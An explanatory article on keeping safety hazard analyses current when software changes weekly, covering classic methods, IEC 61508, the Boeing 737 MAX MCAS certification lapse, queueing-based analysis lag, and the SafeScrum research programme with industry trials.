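# Keeping hazard analysis current when development moves in weekly cycles

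## What hazard analysis is and how it goes out of date

In hazard analysis, safety engineers try to find out how a system could cause harm before anyone is hurt. They do this for aircraft, chemical plants, railway signals and medical devices, and increasingly for software. The result is a list of dangerous situations, with the possible causes of each and the measures against it, which designers use to decide what the system must never do. Most established methods come from industries where a product's design was settled before anyone built it, so analysts could study the drawings and expect their results to stay true for years. Many products now change every week, so an analysis of last month's version may be wrong about this month's.

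In hazard analysis, a *loss* is an outcome that the people responsible for a system will not accept, such as death, injury, pollution, a failed mission or data theft. A *hazard* is a state of the system that leads to a loss when conditions around it are unfavourable. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for a newer method called STPA, explain the difference with a nuclear power plant. The release of radioactive material is a hazard, which the plant's engineers can control. Whether it leads to a loss, in this case deaths, also depends on the wind and the location of the nearest city, which they cannot control. A hazard is also different from its cause. Brake failure is a component fault that can cause the hazard of a vehicle being too close to an obstacle, but the same hazard can occur when the brakes work.

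Companies record the results of hazard analysis in two kinds of document. A *hazard log* is a maintained record of known hazards, their treatment and their status. An entry might describe an overpressure in a tank, the relief valve that guards against it, the test that confirmed the valve works and the engineer who still has to sign it off. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Developers write it largely for regulators and outside assessors. Both documents describe a particular version of the system, so they can go out of date if an engineer replaces the relief valve without updating them.

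### Methods that begin with a design

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, originated in the chemical industry. A team goes through the drawings of a plant one section of pipework at a time, combining guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow, temperature and pressure. For "reverse flow" between a pump and a reactor, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what in the design would stop it. The drawings must already exist and show the valves and intended operating values, because the team defines each deviation relative to how the plant is meant to operate.

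In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists a system's components, writes down how each can fail (a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak) and traces each failure's effect on the whole system. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes FMEA as a structured bottom-up analysis. The analyst needs a parts list and a fair idea of how the parts connect. When a designer swaps a component, the analyst has to redo its rows in the FMEA table. Adding a connection can also make the rows for the components at both ends wrong, even though neither component has changed.

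Fault tree analysis starts with one unwanted event, say a ruptured tank, and works down through the failures that could produce it. An AND gate joins failures that must all happen, and an OR gate joins failures of which any one is enough. If two failures are independent and each has a probability of one in a thousand, an AND gate gives one in a million and an OR gate gives about two in a thousand. The gates reproduce the logic of a particular design, so the design has to exist first. Suppose the AND gate joins the failures of two parts, and a later change powers both from one supply, which itself fails one time in a thousand. The true probability is now roughly one in a thousand, but the old tree still gives one in a million.

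Leveson and Thomas have a more basic objection to all three methods. Analysts who use them take a system apart, study the pieces or chains of events separately and then combine the results, which works only if the pieces behave the same way alone as they do together. In one of their examples, the Mars Polar Lander, no component broke. The landing legs produced false sensor signals as they unfolded, the software treated these as touchdown, and the descent engines shut off 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas advocate a competing method, so they are not neutral judges of the older ones, but their objection matters for software, where a change often alters how working parts interact without breaking any of them.

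Standards have fixed this order of work. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for the safety of electrical and programmable electronic systems, and several industries have derived their own standards from it. Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen outline its requirements in *The application of Safe Scrum to IEC 61508 certifiable software*. The developer's first four phases are the concept, the overall scope, the hazard and risk analysis, and the overall safety requirements. The risk analysis yields a safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependably a safety function must work. Software developers must then use the techniques that the standard's annexes recommend for that level, or explain in writing why another technique is just as good. They must also be able to trace each requirement to the code that meets it, and must validate the result. The researchers count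 372 sections in the part on software alone, including bullet points.

In IEC 61508, operation is phase 14 and modification is phase 15. The standard allows change, and a developer who modifies a system has to return to whichever earlier phases the modification affects. But the numbering suggests that the standard was written with occasional changes to a finished product in mind.

### A late change to the Boeing 737 MAX

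Civil aviation follows a similar order. An aircraft maker begins with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers work out what would happen if each function stopped or worked incorrectly, and grade the effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade determines how reliable the equipment must be and how much evidence the maker must give the regulator. Near the end of development, engineers check the finished design against those requirements in a system safety assessment. Official inquiries into the 737 MAX have documented in unusual detail what happened when its design changed between these two assessments.

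The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push its nose up when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight-control software. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to bring the nose down without a command from the pilots. In the first design, it worked only at high speed and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Late in 2012, Boeing used a flight simulator to test what would happen if MCAS made that movement when it should not, and graded the hazard "major". These figures come from the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee.

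In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable in the flight programme. The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed. MCAS now had more than four times the authority that Boeing had assessed in 2012.

Boeing did reassess the hazard. Pilots tried the larger low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it minor, according to KNKT. Engineers reasoned that the high-speed tests, which had produced the worse rating, remained valid because the high-speed limit had barely changed. The overall rating stayed at "major". That rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously, according to the Indonesian conclusions quoted by AirInsight, a trade site.

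Boeing did not update the rest of the safety analysis as the design changed. It had analysed combinations of failures for Revision C of the software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, certified the aircraft with Revision E. The FAA later convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. The panel reported in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that it had found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software later than Revision C. Boeing explained that high speed was the critical regime, so adding the low-speed values did not require a revised analysis.

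This seems to conflict with KNKT's account of a second evaluation in 2016, but both are probably right. KNKT found the re-evaluation noted in a requirements document, and it seems never to have been added to the safety assessment.

The second evaluation also shared a weakness with the first. Boeing had reproduced the stabiliser's movement in the simulator but not the fault that caused it, so the pilots had little else to deal with. MCAS took its input from one of the two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the airflow, as staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure stressed in 2020. A false reading from that sensor would also trigger the stall warning, which shakes the pilot's control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB found that Boeing's tests had included none of these effects.

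Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, fast enough to travel a little over one degree in that time. The original function would reach its 0.6-degree limit and stop after about two seconds, before the four seconds were up, but the version revised in 2016 could run for more than nine. Flight recorders from the two aircraft that later crashed show initial nose-down movements lasting ten and nine seconds.

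Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The automatic nose-down command activated more than 20 times in the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight. Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one because it assumed the crew would restore the aircraft's trim after each.

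The FAA was poorly placed to notice any of this. In a May 2012 briefing for the agency, MCAS took up two lines of text in 482 slides, according to a timeline by the Transportation Department's inspector general (Insurance Journal, 2020). FAA staff who took part in flight tests knew about the later revision, but certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not (Courthouse News). The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* still concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. That process was weak at sending changed designs back for analysis, and the international panel recommended adding feedback paths for this purpose.

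An updated assessment might not have prevented the crashes. They had several causes, including a misaligned replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and the 2016 re-rating shows that a company can repeat an assessment and get the same result if it keeps the same assumptions. However, the panel believed that closer FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

### From years to weeks

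The Boeing 737 MAX was certified about five years after Boeing applied, and a year after the change to MCAS, part of its flight control software. Software teams often have only a few weeks between making a change and releasing it.

Many of them use Scrum, which organises development into *sprints*, fixed periods of usually one to four weeks. The team keeps a *backlog*, an ordered list of the remaining work or requirements, and takes the top items from it at the start of each sprint. By the end of the sprint, the team has built and tested an increment, a working piece of the product, and demonstrates it to the customer, who may then reorder the backlog. Requirements are supposed to change as people learn from each increment. This suits customers who cannot say in advance exactly what they need, but there is no obvious point when the design is complete enough for a conventional HAZOP or fault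 tree. SafeScrum, an adaptation of Scrum for safety-critical software, was an early attempt to address this problem.

DevOps shortens the cycle further by joining development and operation in one loop, in which automated tests check each change, an automated pipeline releases it, and monitoring of the running system informs the next change. A team that releases several times a day has no equivalent to the last day of a sprint, when a safety engineer can inspect what the team has built.

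### Analysis lag

*Analysis lag* here means the time between a change going into use and the hazard analysis covering it. It has no standard measure. For the extended MCAS, the lag began when the MAX entered service in 2017 and had not ended when the first aircraft crashed.

A result from queueing theory, which the American researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects this lag to the number of changes in use that nobody has analysed:

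items waiting = arrival rate × time in process

Suppose a team releases five safety-relevant changes each week and takes three weeks after each release to finish updating the hazard analysis. On average, 5 × 3 = 15 changes are in use without a finished analysis. If the team cut the delay to one week, that number would fall to five. If it instead doubled its rate of change and kept the three-week delay, the number would rise to 30.

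Little's law holds for long-run averages in any stable queue, whatever order the analysts work in and however much the analyses vary in length. An auditor can also use it to calculate the average lag by dividing the number of unanalysed changes by the number that arrive each week. A company with 40 unanalysed changes in its log and five new ones each week has an average lag of eight weeks, even if its written procedure specifies two. If the team held every change back until its analysis was finished, the lag would be zero, but the same number of changes would be waiting outside the product.

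The analysis has an average lag only if the backlog is stable. Otherwise, the lag depends on when it is measured. If five changes arrive each week and the analysts can finish only four, the backlog grows by one change a week indefinitely. Starting from nothing, it reaches 52 after a year, and a change that joins the queue at that point waits about 13 weeks. After two years, the wait is 26 weeks.

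Matching the arrival rate exactly is not enough either. Changes come in bursts and some analyses drag on, and a team with no slack cannot recover the time it loses. The simplest queueing model, in which changes arrive at random and a team works through them one at a time with randomly varying durations, gives an average lag of 1 ÷ (capacity − arrival rate). For the same five changes a week, again as an illustration:

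| Analyses the team can finish per week | Average lag | Changes in use but not analysed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 week | 5 |
| 5.33 | 3 weeks | 15 |
| 5.1 | 10 weeks | 50 |
| 5 or fewer | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Between the second row and the third, the lag more than triples, although the team loses less than five per cent of its capacity, a loss that one analyst's sick leave could cause.

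If anything, these counts understate the problem, because they treat each change as separate. Fifteen unanalysed changes form 105 pairs, and any pair might interact. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly complained that the rule under which the FAA certifies changed aircraft dealt effectively with discrete changes but not with their cumulative effects.

### Three ways of being out of date

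A stale analysis is easiest to find when the hazard is already known and its controls have changed. Boeing's hazard assessment already included unwanted movement of the stabiliser by MCAS, and the 0.6-degree limit helped keep the effects tolerable. When Boeing raised the limit, the reasoning behind the assessment was no longer correct, although the description of the hazard still was. A developer can catch this kind of error by linking each entry in the hazard log to the parts of the design that control the hazard, so that anyone who changes one of those parts also sees the entry.

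Such links do not help with a hazard that nobody has listed. Boeing's analysis of failed airflow-angle sensors covered a single worst case, in which one sensor was lost and the other gave false readings. Boeing already classed that case as catastrophic, so it did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. But MCAS, acting on one bad sensor, could push the nose down repeatedly while a string of alerts distracted the crew. Finding that hazard required a new search of the design, which takes far longer than correcting an existing entry. The international panel had the impression that Boeing used its hazard assessments to document the existing design rather than to look for new hazards.

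An assumption about use can also become false while the product stays the same. Boeing expected MAX pilots to have experience of the previous 737. Some airlines, including Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX as a new pilot. Boeing's engineers had recorded their assumptions in separate coordination sheets, and the panel could see no obvious feedback loop for checking that the assumptions remained valid. A count of unanalysed changes does not include this kind of failure, because the design has not changed. The developer will learn of it only by watching how people use the system.

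## SafeScrum, 2011–2018: hazard analysis around the sprints

SafeScrum began in Norway in 2011, when safety experts met a specialist in agile software development, the family of methods that includes Scrum. They worked at the research institute SINTEF and the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). According to SINTEF's short history of the method, *SafeScrum*, they developed it further in a research project from 2013 to 2018. One industrial partner was Autronica, which makes fire detection systems, and several of the group's examples involve fire alarms. The group's basic idea was to keep the main hazard analysis outside the sprints and put smaller safety checks inside them.

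### Starting from the certificate

In 2012, Stålhane and colleagues wrote that the main obstacle to agile work on safety-critical systems was getting the product certified, not proving that the method would work. A railway signal manufacturer, for instance, needs an independent assessor to confirm that its product conforms to the relevant standard, and the assessor examines both the product and how the company developed it. The group therefore started with the text of IEC 61508.

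Three experts went through the standard's 372 sections on software and judged whether a team using Scrum would fulfil each one. One specialised in safety and software engineering, one was a certified safety assessor, and one specialised in agile development. They marked each section "OK", "?" if they needed to discuss it, or "Not OK" if Scrum or the standard would have to be adapted. In the first round, they marked 49 sections, about 13 per cent, "?" or "Not OK". They then discussed each "?" until they could mark it "OK" or "Not OK". In a second round, they assumed a modified Scrum, with most planning and all system-level safety analysis moved outside it. That left 15 requirements on which both the Scrum team and the assessor would have to be somewhat flexible.

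Nine of the 15 problems came from the clause on designing the software and ensuring its safety. Of all 15, seven concerned documentation and proof of conformance, four design, three planning and one traceability. The design problems were fairly mild, because most agile teams already do some design in advance. The researchers cite a 2009 survey of 280 people in which 70 per cent of agile projects modelled the high-level architecture at the start.

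Documentation was harder. *Scrum, documentation and the IEC 61508-3:2010 software standard*, a 2014 slide presentation by Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, describes the standard as document-driven and process-heavy, whereas Scrum teams prefer to write little down. It was unclear whether an assessor would accept a printed backlog item as a requirement, or code comments as documentation. Auditors for ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard, had already accepted whiteboard photographs with a list of the people present, and at least some IEC 61508 assessors told the researchers they would too.

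The researchers reached the figure of 15 clauses by taking the most awkward activities out of Scrum. The figure therefore shows only how well the programming part of a project fits the standard, not whether a hazard analysis done outside Scrum can keep up with the team inside it.

The group later repeated the exercise for two more standards. *Safety standards and Scrum* (Stålhane, Myklebust and Hanssen, 2013) reported six issues for IEC 60880, which covers the most critical software in nuclear plants, and 20 for EN 50128, the European railway software standard. Some of the difference came from wording, since terms such as "phase" and "component" have no agreed meaning across the standards. Assessors also disagree about what counts as proof, and the researchers saw no final solution to this. They mainly advised involving the assessor from the first day. They acknowledged that their proposals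 so far rested on expert judgement.

### From the first analysis to the final validation

A SafeScrum project completes the first four phases of IEC 61508 before the first sprint. The researchers keep the system-level hazard and risk analysis outside Scrum because, they wrote in 2013, software developers are not necessarily good at identifying hazards or assessing risks. The high-level design is also done before the first sprint, but the team can adjust it when preparing each sprint.

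The requirements then go into two backlogs. The functional backlog lists what the product should do for its users. The safety backlog holds requirements from standards, the customer and analyses such as HAZOP. Cross-references connect each functional item to the safety requirements it affects. A team that prefers a single list can tag the safety items instead.

Each sprint runs much as it does in ordinary Scrum, and the team typically writes automated tests before the code. SafeScrum adds the job of maintaining trace information that links each piece of code to its requirement and test. In *Agile practices when developing safety systems*, Myklebust, Lyngby and Stålhane (2018) also add a question to the short daily meeting about whether the completed work affected safety. If someone answers yes, the people with the right knowledge stay after the meeting to deal with it. If someone is unsure,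 the question goes to the RAMS (reliability, availability, maintainability and safety) manager.

At the end of each sprint, the team demonstrates the increment and validates it against the functional and safety requirements. Items that fall short return to the backlog. If this RAMS validation uncovers a new hazard, the project revises its safety requirements outside Scrum and adds the new ones to the backlog. The initial hazard analysis can therefore change during development, but only if somebody notices the hazard in the increment.

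An independent safety validator from outside the team checks whether the product meets its safety requirements, and may attend each sprint's validation and the retrospective, where the team discusses how to work better. An assessor, also from outside the team, judges conformity with the standard and does not normally attend every validation. The team should contact the assessor as soon as it finds a deviation from the standard or is unsure what the standard requires.

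Involving the assessor early reduces rework, but the assessor may then certify a process they helped design. The researchers suggested using one assessor as a "sparring partner" during the project and another for certification, preferably both from the same organisation. This helps, although the second assessor may be reluctant to reject something a colleague has already approved.

After the last sprint, a final RAMS validation covers the whole product. The researchers expected it to be less extensive than in a conventional project because the team would already have validated most of the system in pieces, but in 2012 they had no measurements to support this. The team also saves less work if, for example, it changes code in the ninth sprint that it validated in the third, because it has to validate that code again. It needs accurate trace information to know when this is necessary.

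Stålhane and colleagues also argued that safety analysis works better on small increments because analysts can focus. This is plausible for faults within an increment but less convincing for hazards like the one that destroyed the Mars Polar Lander, because an analyst who sees one increment at a time may miss how parts that each work correctly can combine to cause a failure. *Toward integrating a system theoretic safety analysis in an agile development process* (2016) proposed replacing RAMS validation with STPA in each sprint.

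### Are safety requirements stable?

Keeping the main hazard analysis outside Scrum makes sense if its results stay valid while the team works. The 2012 paper justifies this with the observation that safety requirements are "quite stable", while functional requirements can change considerably. The researchers repeated this observation in several later papers without saying how many projects it came from or how many requirements had changed.

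It is believable for the products they had in mind. Fire alarms and railway signals have had the same purpose for a long time. In the reference design for the European Train Control System, the core hazard is that a train exceeds its safe speed or distance, and a software team is unlikely to change that in a sprint.

The 2012 paper itself contains contrary evidence. Its literature review mentions a tutorial on agile development for products regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, by Morsicato and Shoemaker, who had discovered most of their hazards as the system evolved. Stålhane and colleagues cite this as an advantage of agile development, which it may be, but a team that keeps finding hazards will also keep adding safety requirements. In 2013 they named two main causes of change in safety requirements: revised standards, which are rare, and new hazards found during validation.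 They did not say how common the second was.

Safety requirements can change often as a group even if each one rarely changes. Suppose a product has 100 safety requirements, and each has a 99 per cent chance of staying unchanged through a given sprint. If the changes are independent, the chance that all 100 stay unchanged is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. At least one would then change in nearly two sprints out of three. A company could check its own rate by counting the safety items it added or altered in each sprint and noting which came from newly discovered hazards.

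A more serious difficulty is that a product can stop meeting a safety requirement even though the requirement hasn't changed. "The alarm must sound in time" may stay the same for 20 years, but any change to the code that reads the detectors could make the alarm late. Changes to MCAS left its hazard assessment out of date in much the same way.

Stålhane, Katta and Myklebust write in *Change Impact Analysis in Agile Development* that new or altered requirements may invalidate the HAZOP, FMEA and risk analysis done before the first sprint, and force the company to repeat all or part of them. The cross-references between the backlogs are meant to show when this has happened, but how well they do so depends on whether someone has entered the right links. Katta had built a prototype tool, ToSS, to manage such links, but users had to enter the information by hand. The researchers had tried it only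 in two desk exercises, on a fictitious aircraft and a remote air traffic control tower, and neither involved agile development.

### Change impact analysis in two phases

A *change impact analysis* identifies which safety requirements and earlier analyses a proposed change affects. IEC 61508 requires one before a company modifies a safety-related system, and authorisation for the work depends on the result. The analysis must include enough hazard and risk analysis to determine which earlier phases the company has to repeat. It must also account for concurrent modifications.

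The standard gives no guidance on how to do any of this. Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues write in *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?* (2014) that they know of several products that failed to get approval, or reached the market months or years late, because the manufacturer's impact analysis report was inadequate.

Companies usually completed the entire hazard analysis before starting work, got it accepted and did no further analysis. Programmers had to wait for the analysts to finish, and problems found during programming came too late for the report. This was especially awkward for agile teams, which change existing code almost all the time. The researchers quote an anonymous developer: "After the first sprint, everything is maintenance of an existing system."

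They proposed dividing the analysis in two. The first phase still comes before the work, but it is shorter and covers a group of changes. The analysts use trace information to list everything the changes may affect, including code, user documentation, tests and earlier HAZOP or FMEA results. They then assess the risks of making the changes and of leaving the product as it is, and decide who should take part and what testing the changes will need. In their report, they also identify which point in the standard's life cycle the project must return to and which documents must be updated.

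Later in 2014, Stålhane, Hanssen and colleagues described the second phase in *Agile Change Impact Analysis of Safety Critical Software*. It takes place in two meetings that Scrum teams already hold. In sprint planning, the team works out the details of each item and considers whether the requirement or its design will affect safety, perhaps using an FMEA. If there is a problem, the team changes the design or asks the product owner, who is responsible for the backlog, to reconsider the requirement. In the sprint review, the product owner may add, remove or alter items after seeing the result, and the team considers how each change affects the safety integrity level. If the team cannot tell, it asks a safety manager or someone else who can.

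The depth of the analysis depends on the change. For a simple change, one developer can do the analysis and write down why the change counts as simple. For any other change, especially one that concerns a safety requirement, the team traces the affected code, reviews it for possible effects on safety, decides whether to go ahead and writes a report. These results go into a single impact analysis report that grows with the system. The Scrum master, who runs the team's process, keeps it up to date, and the assessor can then follow the decisions as the team makes them.

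Letting one developer decide whether a change is "simple" or "not simple" looks like the weak point. The same paper cites research by Lindvall and Sandahl, who found that software engineers tend to analyse impact by intuition and that many fail to predict the full effect of a change. A developer who overlooks an effect will probably call the change simple, so it won't get the closer review that might have revealed the mistake. A second person could review a sample of the changes marked simple each sprint, which would at least show how often this happens.

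The version for nuclear software is more permissive in that it requires a new impact analysis only when a change alters the software safety requirements specification. Fixes for errors found in testing can normally go straight to the backlog. This reduces the number of analyses, but someone has to be confident, before any analysis, that a fix doesn't change the safety requirements.

Stålhane and colleagues describe their two-phase approach as "conceptual and not yet applied in industry", though they mention two pilot projects that had just begun in Norwegian companies. The benefits they list, such as an earlier start and a more complete analysis, were therefore expectations in 2014.

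### A fire alarm that responds more slowly

The researchers give a fire alarm's response time as an example of a stable safety requirement. It must be shorter than the process safety time, roughly the time between a dangerous event and the last moment a response can still prevent the harm. The following figures are invented to show how the two phases would deal with a change.

Suppose the process safety time is ten seconds. A control panel reads 100 smoke detectors in turn, and each round takes two seconds. In the worst case, smoke reaches a detector just after the panel has read it, so two seconds pass before the next reading. Processing the signal and starting the sirens takes another three seconds. The sirens therefore start within five seconds, well inside the limit.

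Customers complain about false alarms, so the product owner adds an item to the functional backlog requiring the panel to sound the alarm only after three high readings in a row. A cross-reference links this item to the safety requirement on response time. In the first phase, the analysts follow the trace information to the code that reads the detectors, the timing tests and the HAZOP entry for a late alarm. In sprint planning, the team recalculates the delay as three rounds of two seconds plus three seconds, or nine seconds in total. The change is acceptable, but the team should not treat it as simple, because it uses up most of the margin on a safety requirement.

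Now suppose the same sprint contains an item to support 200 detectors, which doubles the length of a round to four seconds. Measured against the existing product, this also looks safe, because four seconds plus three make seven. With both changes in place, however, the panel needs three rounds of four seconds, plus three seconds:

| Worst-case response | 100 detectors | 200 detectors |
|---|---|---|
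| Alarm after one high reading | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Alarm after three high readings | 9 seconds | 15 seconds |

Each change stays within the limit on its own, but the two together exceed it, which is why IEC 61508 requires the analysis to cover concurrent modifications. In the second phase of SafeScrum's analysis, the team goes through the backlog one item at a time, so it would have to add a check on the whole sprint. Without that check, a timing test with 200 detectors could still expose the problem before the sprint review. If the items had come in successive sprints, the team would have seen the conflict in the second calculation, provided it started from the current nine-second figure and not the figures in the original analysis.

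The team could ask the product owner to drop one of the items, or it could change the design. If the panel read a suspicious detector again after one second and after two, without waiting for a full round, the worst case would be nine seconds (four plus two plus three). But this design needs its own analysis, because in a real fire smoke might reach 50 detectors within moments, and the panel could spend so long rereading them that it reached the rest late. The team would record the decision and its reasons in the impact analysis report, and add a test for smoke reaching many detectors at once.

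### Hazards and safety measures as backlog items

Developers work from the backlog and may never open the hazard analysis. Myklebust and Stålhane tried to address this in *Safety Stories* (2016). Agile teams often write requirements as user stories, short descriptions of a feature from the point of view of the person who wants it. A *safety story* is a user story that includes one or more safety requirements. It is meant to give developers and safety specialists the same understanding of a problem.

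The 2018 paper on agile practices gives a template for stating what the system must achieve or avoid to keep a certain function safe. For the fire alarm, a team might write, "To keep fire detection safe, the system must sound the alarm within ten seconds." The story should also refer to the analysis that led to it, such as a row in an FMEA table. A developer who wants to relax the limit can then find out why it exists, and an analyst who revises the row can use the link to see which story, and so which code, may need to change.

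A *hazard story* describes a hazard itself in story form. Myklebust and colleagues recommend using hazard stories and safety stories before the first sprint, and list both as ways to cope with requirements that are ambiguous, incomplete or frequently changed. Neither kind of story identifies hazards, so someone still has to do the analysis first, or at least suspect a danger.

To start that analysis early, Stålhane and Myklebust suggested in *Early safety analysis* (2016) that analysts begin from high-level requirements and rough sketches. They can fill the gaps with generic failure modes for an FMEA, along with fault trees and hazard lists from the same industry. This partly answers the complaint that conventional methods need a finished design. The approach suits fire alarms, the paper's example, better than products with no predecessors, for which there are no hazard lists to borrow.

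The hazard log also needs frequent updating in a project of this kind. The group presented a method for this in *The Agile Hazard Log approach* (Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues, 2017), a paper at a European conference on safety and reliability. According to *The Agile Safety Plan* (Myklebust, Stålhane and Lyngby, 2016), a project often takes its first hazards from the manufacturer's and buyer's existing logs, then adds those it identifies itself. Later entries can come from change impact analyses. In the fire alarm example, the rereading of suspicious detectors would justify such an entry, even though the team introduced the rereading to solve another problem.

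### The safety plan and the safety case

A *safety plan* sets out who will do which safety work on a project, when, and with what resources. Myklebust and colleagues recommend starting the plan early and filling it in as information arrives. They say companies often start too late because they believe they need to know everything about the project before writing the plan.

Their *agile safety plan* takes the list of contents from EN 50126, a railway standard, and adapts items where necessary. The project's scope may change several times. The team can review whether its safety requirements are adequate in backlog refinement meetings, where it prepares items for the next sprint, and can decide in sprint planning whether the plan itself needs an update. The software architecture, however, should be in place before the first sprint, and the researchers accept that much of the risk work should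 also happen by then. Their plan therefore makes the analysis easier to revise but doesn't make it a sprint activity.

Paperwork takes a large share of project resources, up to half in some projects. When the group studied the documents needed for IEC 61508 certification, it found that companies could reuse more than half of them. A manufacturer that modifies a certified product can start from the existing safety plan and safety case, and mainly has to justify the changes and their effects. The danger is that an old assumption stays in a reused document because nobody had a reason to reread that page.

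An *agile safety case* applies the same approach to the argument that the product is safe. The manufacturer writes it alongside the software, and the certification body can examine the current version at any point in the project. IEC 61508 did not require a safety case at the time, though the railway and automotive standards did, and the researchers wanted the next edition to include one.

The need for this became clear late in the project. SINTEF reports that some manufacturers issued the safety case up to six months after writing the last code, but does not say how many or give the typical delay. If a manufacturer holds the product back until the safety case is ready, the delay does not count as analysis lag, but finished changes wait for up to six months, the length of 13 two-week sprints.

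Certification bodies told SINTEF in 2015 that they would accept the SafeScrum approach. The IEC 61508 committee, where a few experts had at first opposed it, also came to accept it that year. Hanssen, Stålhane and Myklebust published a book on the method in 2018. They offer it as a set of ideas to adapt, with selected examples from industry.

In their 2018 paper, Myklebust and colleagues also acknowledged limits on how far SafeScrum could speed up releases. They wrote that safety-critical code is not "shippable" as often as ordinary software, and that continuous integration is harder because the manufacturer may have to finish a safety case and involve an assessor. A team often needs several sprints to produce something it can test as a system. They also explained why delays have become a bigger problem. In 2017, Chinese security researchers hacked a Tesla and applied its brakes remotely,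 and the company patched the vulnerabilities within two weeks. A manufacturer that needs six months to issue a safety case would have to release such a patch without one or leave the brakes vulnerable in the meantime.

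## What regulated companies found when they tried agile safety work, 2010–2020

SafeScrum's developers had little field experience to check their ideas against. In 2010, Cawley, Wang and Richardson reviewed the literature on agile development in regulated industries and found 21 relevant works. *Scaling Agile Methods to Regulated Environments* (Fitzgerald, Stol and colleagues, 2013) reports that fourteen of these were peer-reviewed, and only four of those fourteen were empirical. Two of the four covered embedded software, not regulation. *An Exploratory Study on Applying Scrum for Safety-Critical Systems* (2017), in which researchers in Stuttgart tried a version of Scrum on a student project, still described practical experience as limited.

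A few companies tried agile methods in these years and let researchers observe. The researchers mostly recorded audit times, paperwork, delivery speed and staff opinions, and almost none of them counted hazards.

### Audits every three weeks at QUMAS

Fitzgerald and colleagues studied QUMAS, a company in Cork whose software helps life-science companies manage the documents they need for regulators. A fault in this software is more likely to damage records than to harm patients. Since it was founded in 1994, QUMAS had used the waterfall method, in which a team finishes each stage of development before starting the next. It moved to Scrum over about two years. The researchers held six workshops there over 15 months, with two to four participants each, and had full access to the development records. Two of the four authors worked for QUMAS.

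The company's version, which the researchers call R-Scrum (for "regulated"), has three-week sprints. Within three days of the end of each sprint, quality staff who are independent of the developers audit it for missing trace links, unfinished tasks and departures from procedure. The audit typically takes half a day. They record the root cause of any problem, and the correction goes into the backlog. Before a release, the team runs a "hardening sprint" to finish the user documentation and close every open issue.

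Under the waterfall process, QUMAS typically audited releases no more than once a year. Now a change made on the first day of a sprint waits at most about 24 days for its audit. Fitzgerald and colleagues call this "continuous compliance".

QUMAS also bought tools that link each piece of code to a task when a developer submits it, and through the task to the original requirement and the tests. Outside auditors, who visited about once a month, could search these links themselves, and audits fell from two days to less than one. This is one of the few before-and-after figures from any of these trials. However, it comes from the company, and because QUMAS introduced the tools together with Scrum, it is unclear how much time each saved.

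The sprint audits check whether the developers followed the procedure, so a sprint with complete paperwork would pass even if it had introduced a hazard nobody had thought of. Under the heading of safety and security, the researchers mainly describe a four-level priority scale for tasks and bugs, electronic signatures and password rules. They did not measure hazards found or missed, accidents, or the time needed to update a hazard analysis. The QUMAS case therefore shows that a company can check compliance every few weeks, but not that it can keep a hazard analysis current at that pace.

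### SafeScrum in Norway and the Netherlands

In ordinary Scrum, no one is specifically responsible for quality assurance, and the team is expected to notice problems in its daily meetings, sprint reviews and retrospectives. Hanssen, Haugset and colleagues found in an industrial project that this was not enough for software that had to meet IEC 61508 (*Quality assurance in scrum applied to safety critical software*, 2016). They went back to the standard, consulted an independent assessor and worked with the Scrum team to identify the additional tasks it needed. The version of SafeScrum published in 2018 includes a separate quality assurer.

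This result is useful because it comes from the method's own developers and goes against what many Scrum teams assume. Heeager (2012) had already described the difficulty of introducing quality assurance into agile work at a small software organisation, in one of two case studies of safety-critical development. The Norwegian trial identified gaps in a process, but the researchers did not test whether filling them led the team to find more hazards. *Introducing agile practices into development processes of safety critical software* describes SafeScrum's practices as well justified but its safety assurance as "still a work in progress".

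The Dutch trial was much smaller. *Agile Development of Applications as a Medical Device in a Small Enterprise* (van der Veen, 2021), a master's thesis at the University of Twente, adapted SafeScrum for Fris & Fruitig, a software company with four employees. It reduced SafeScrum's seven documents to three: a requirements specification, a system design, and a combined plan for development, safety and maintenance. That count excludes a separate record of hazards and risks. It also cut ten roles to three within the team, plus an outside safety assessor.

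Three developers, including van der Veen, used the method for two three-week sprints in August and September 2020 while building an app to guide patients through exercises after surgery for oesophageal cancer. In the first sprint, they left some code reviews until the end or forgot them, because they had assigned either several reviewers or none. They solved this by naming one reviewer for each change. They could keep the documents up to date, but three people could not fill all the roles and still write software at a reasonable speed. Van der Veen recommends a team of five.

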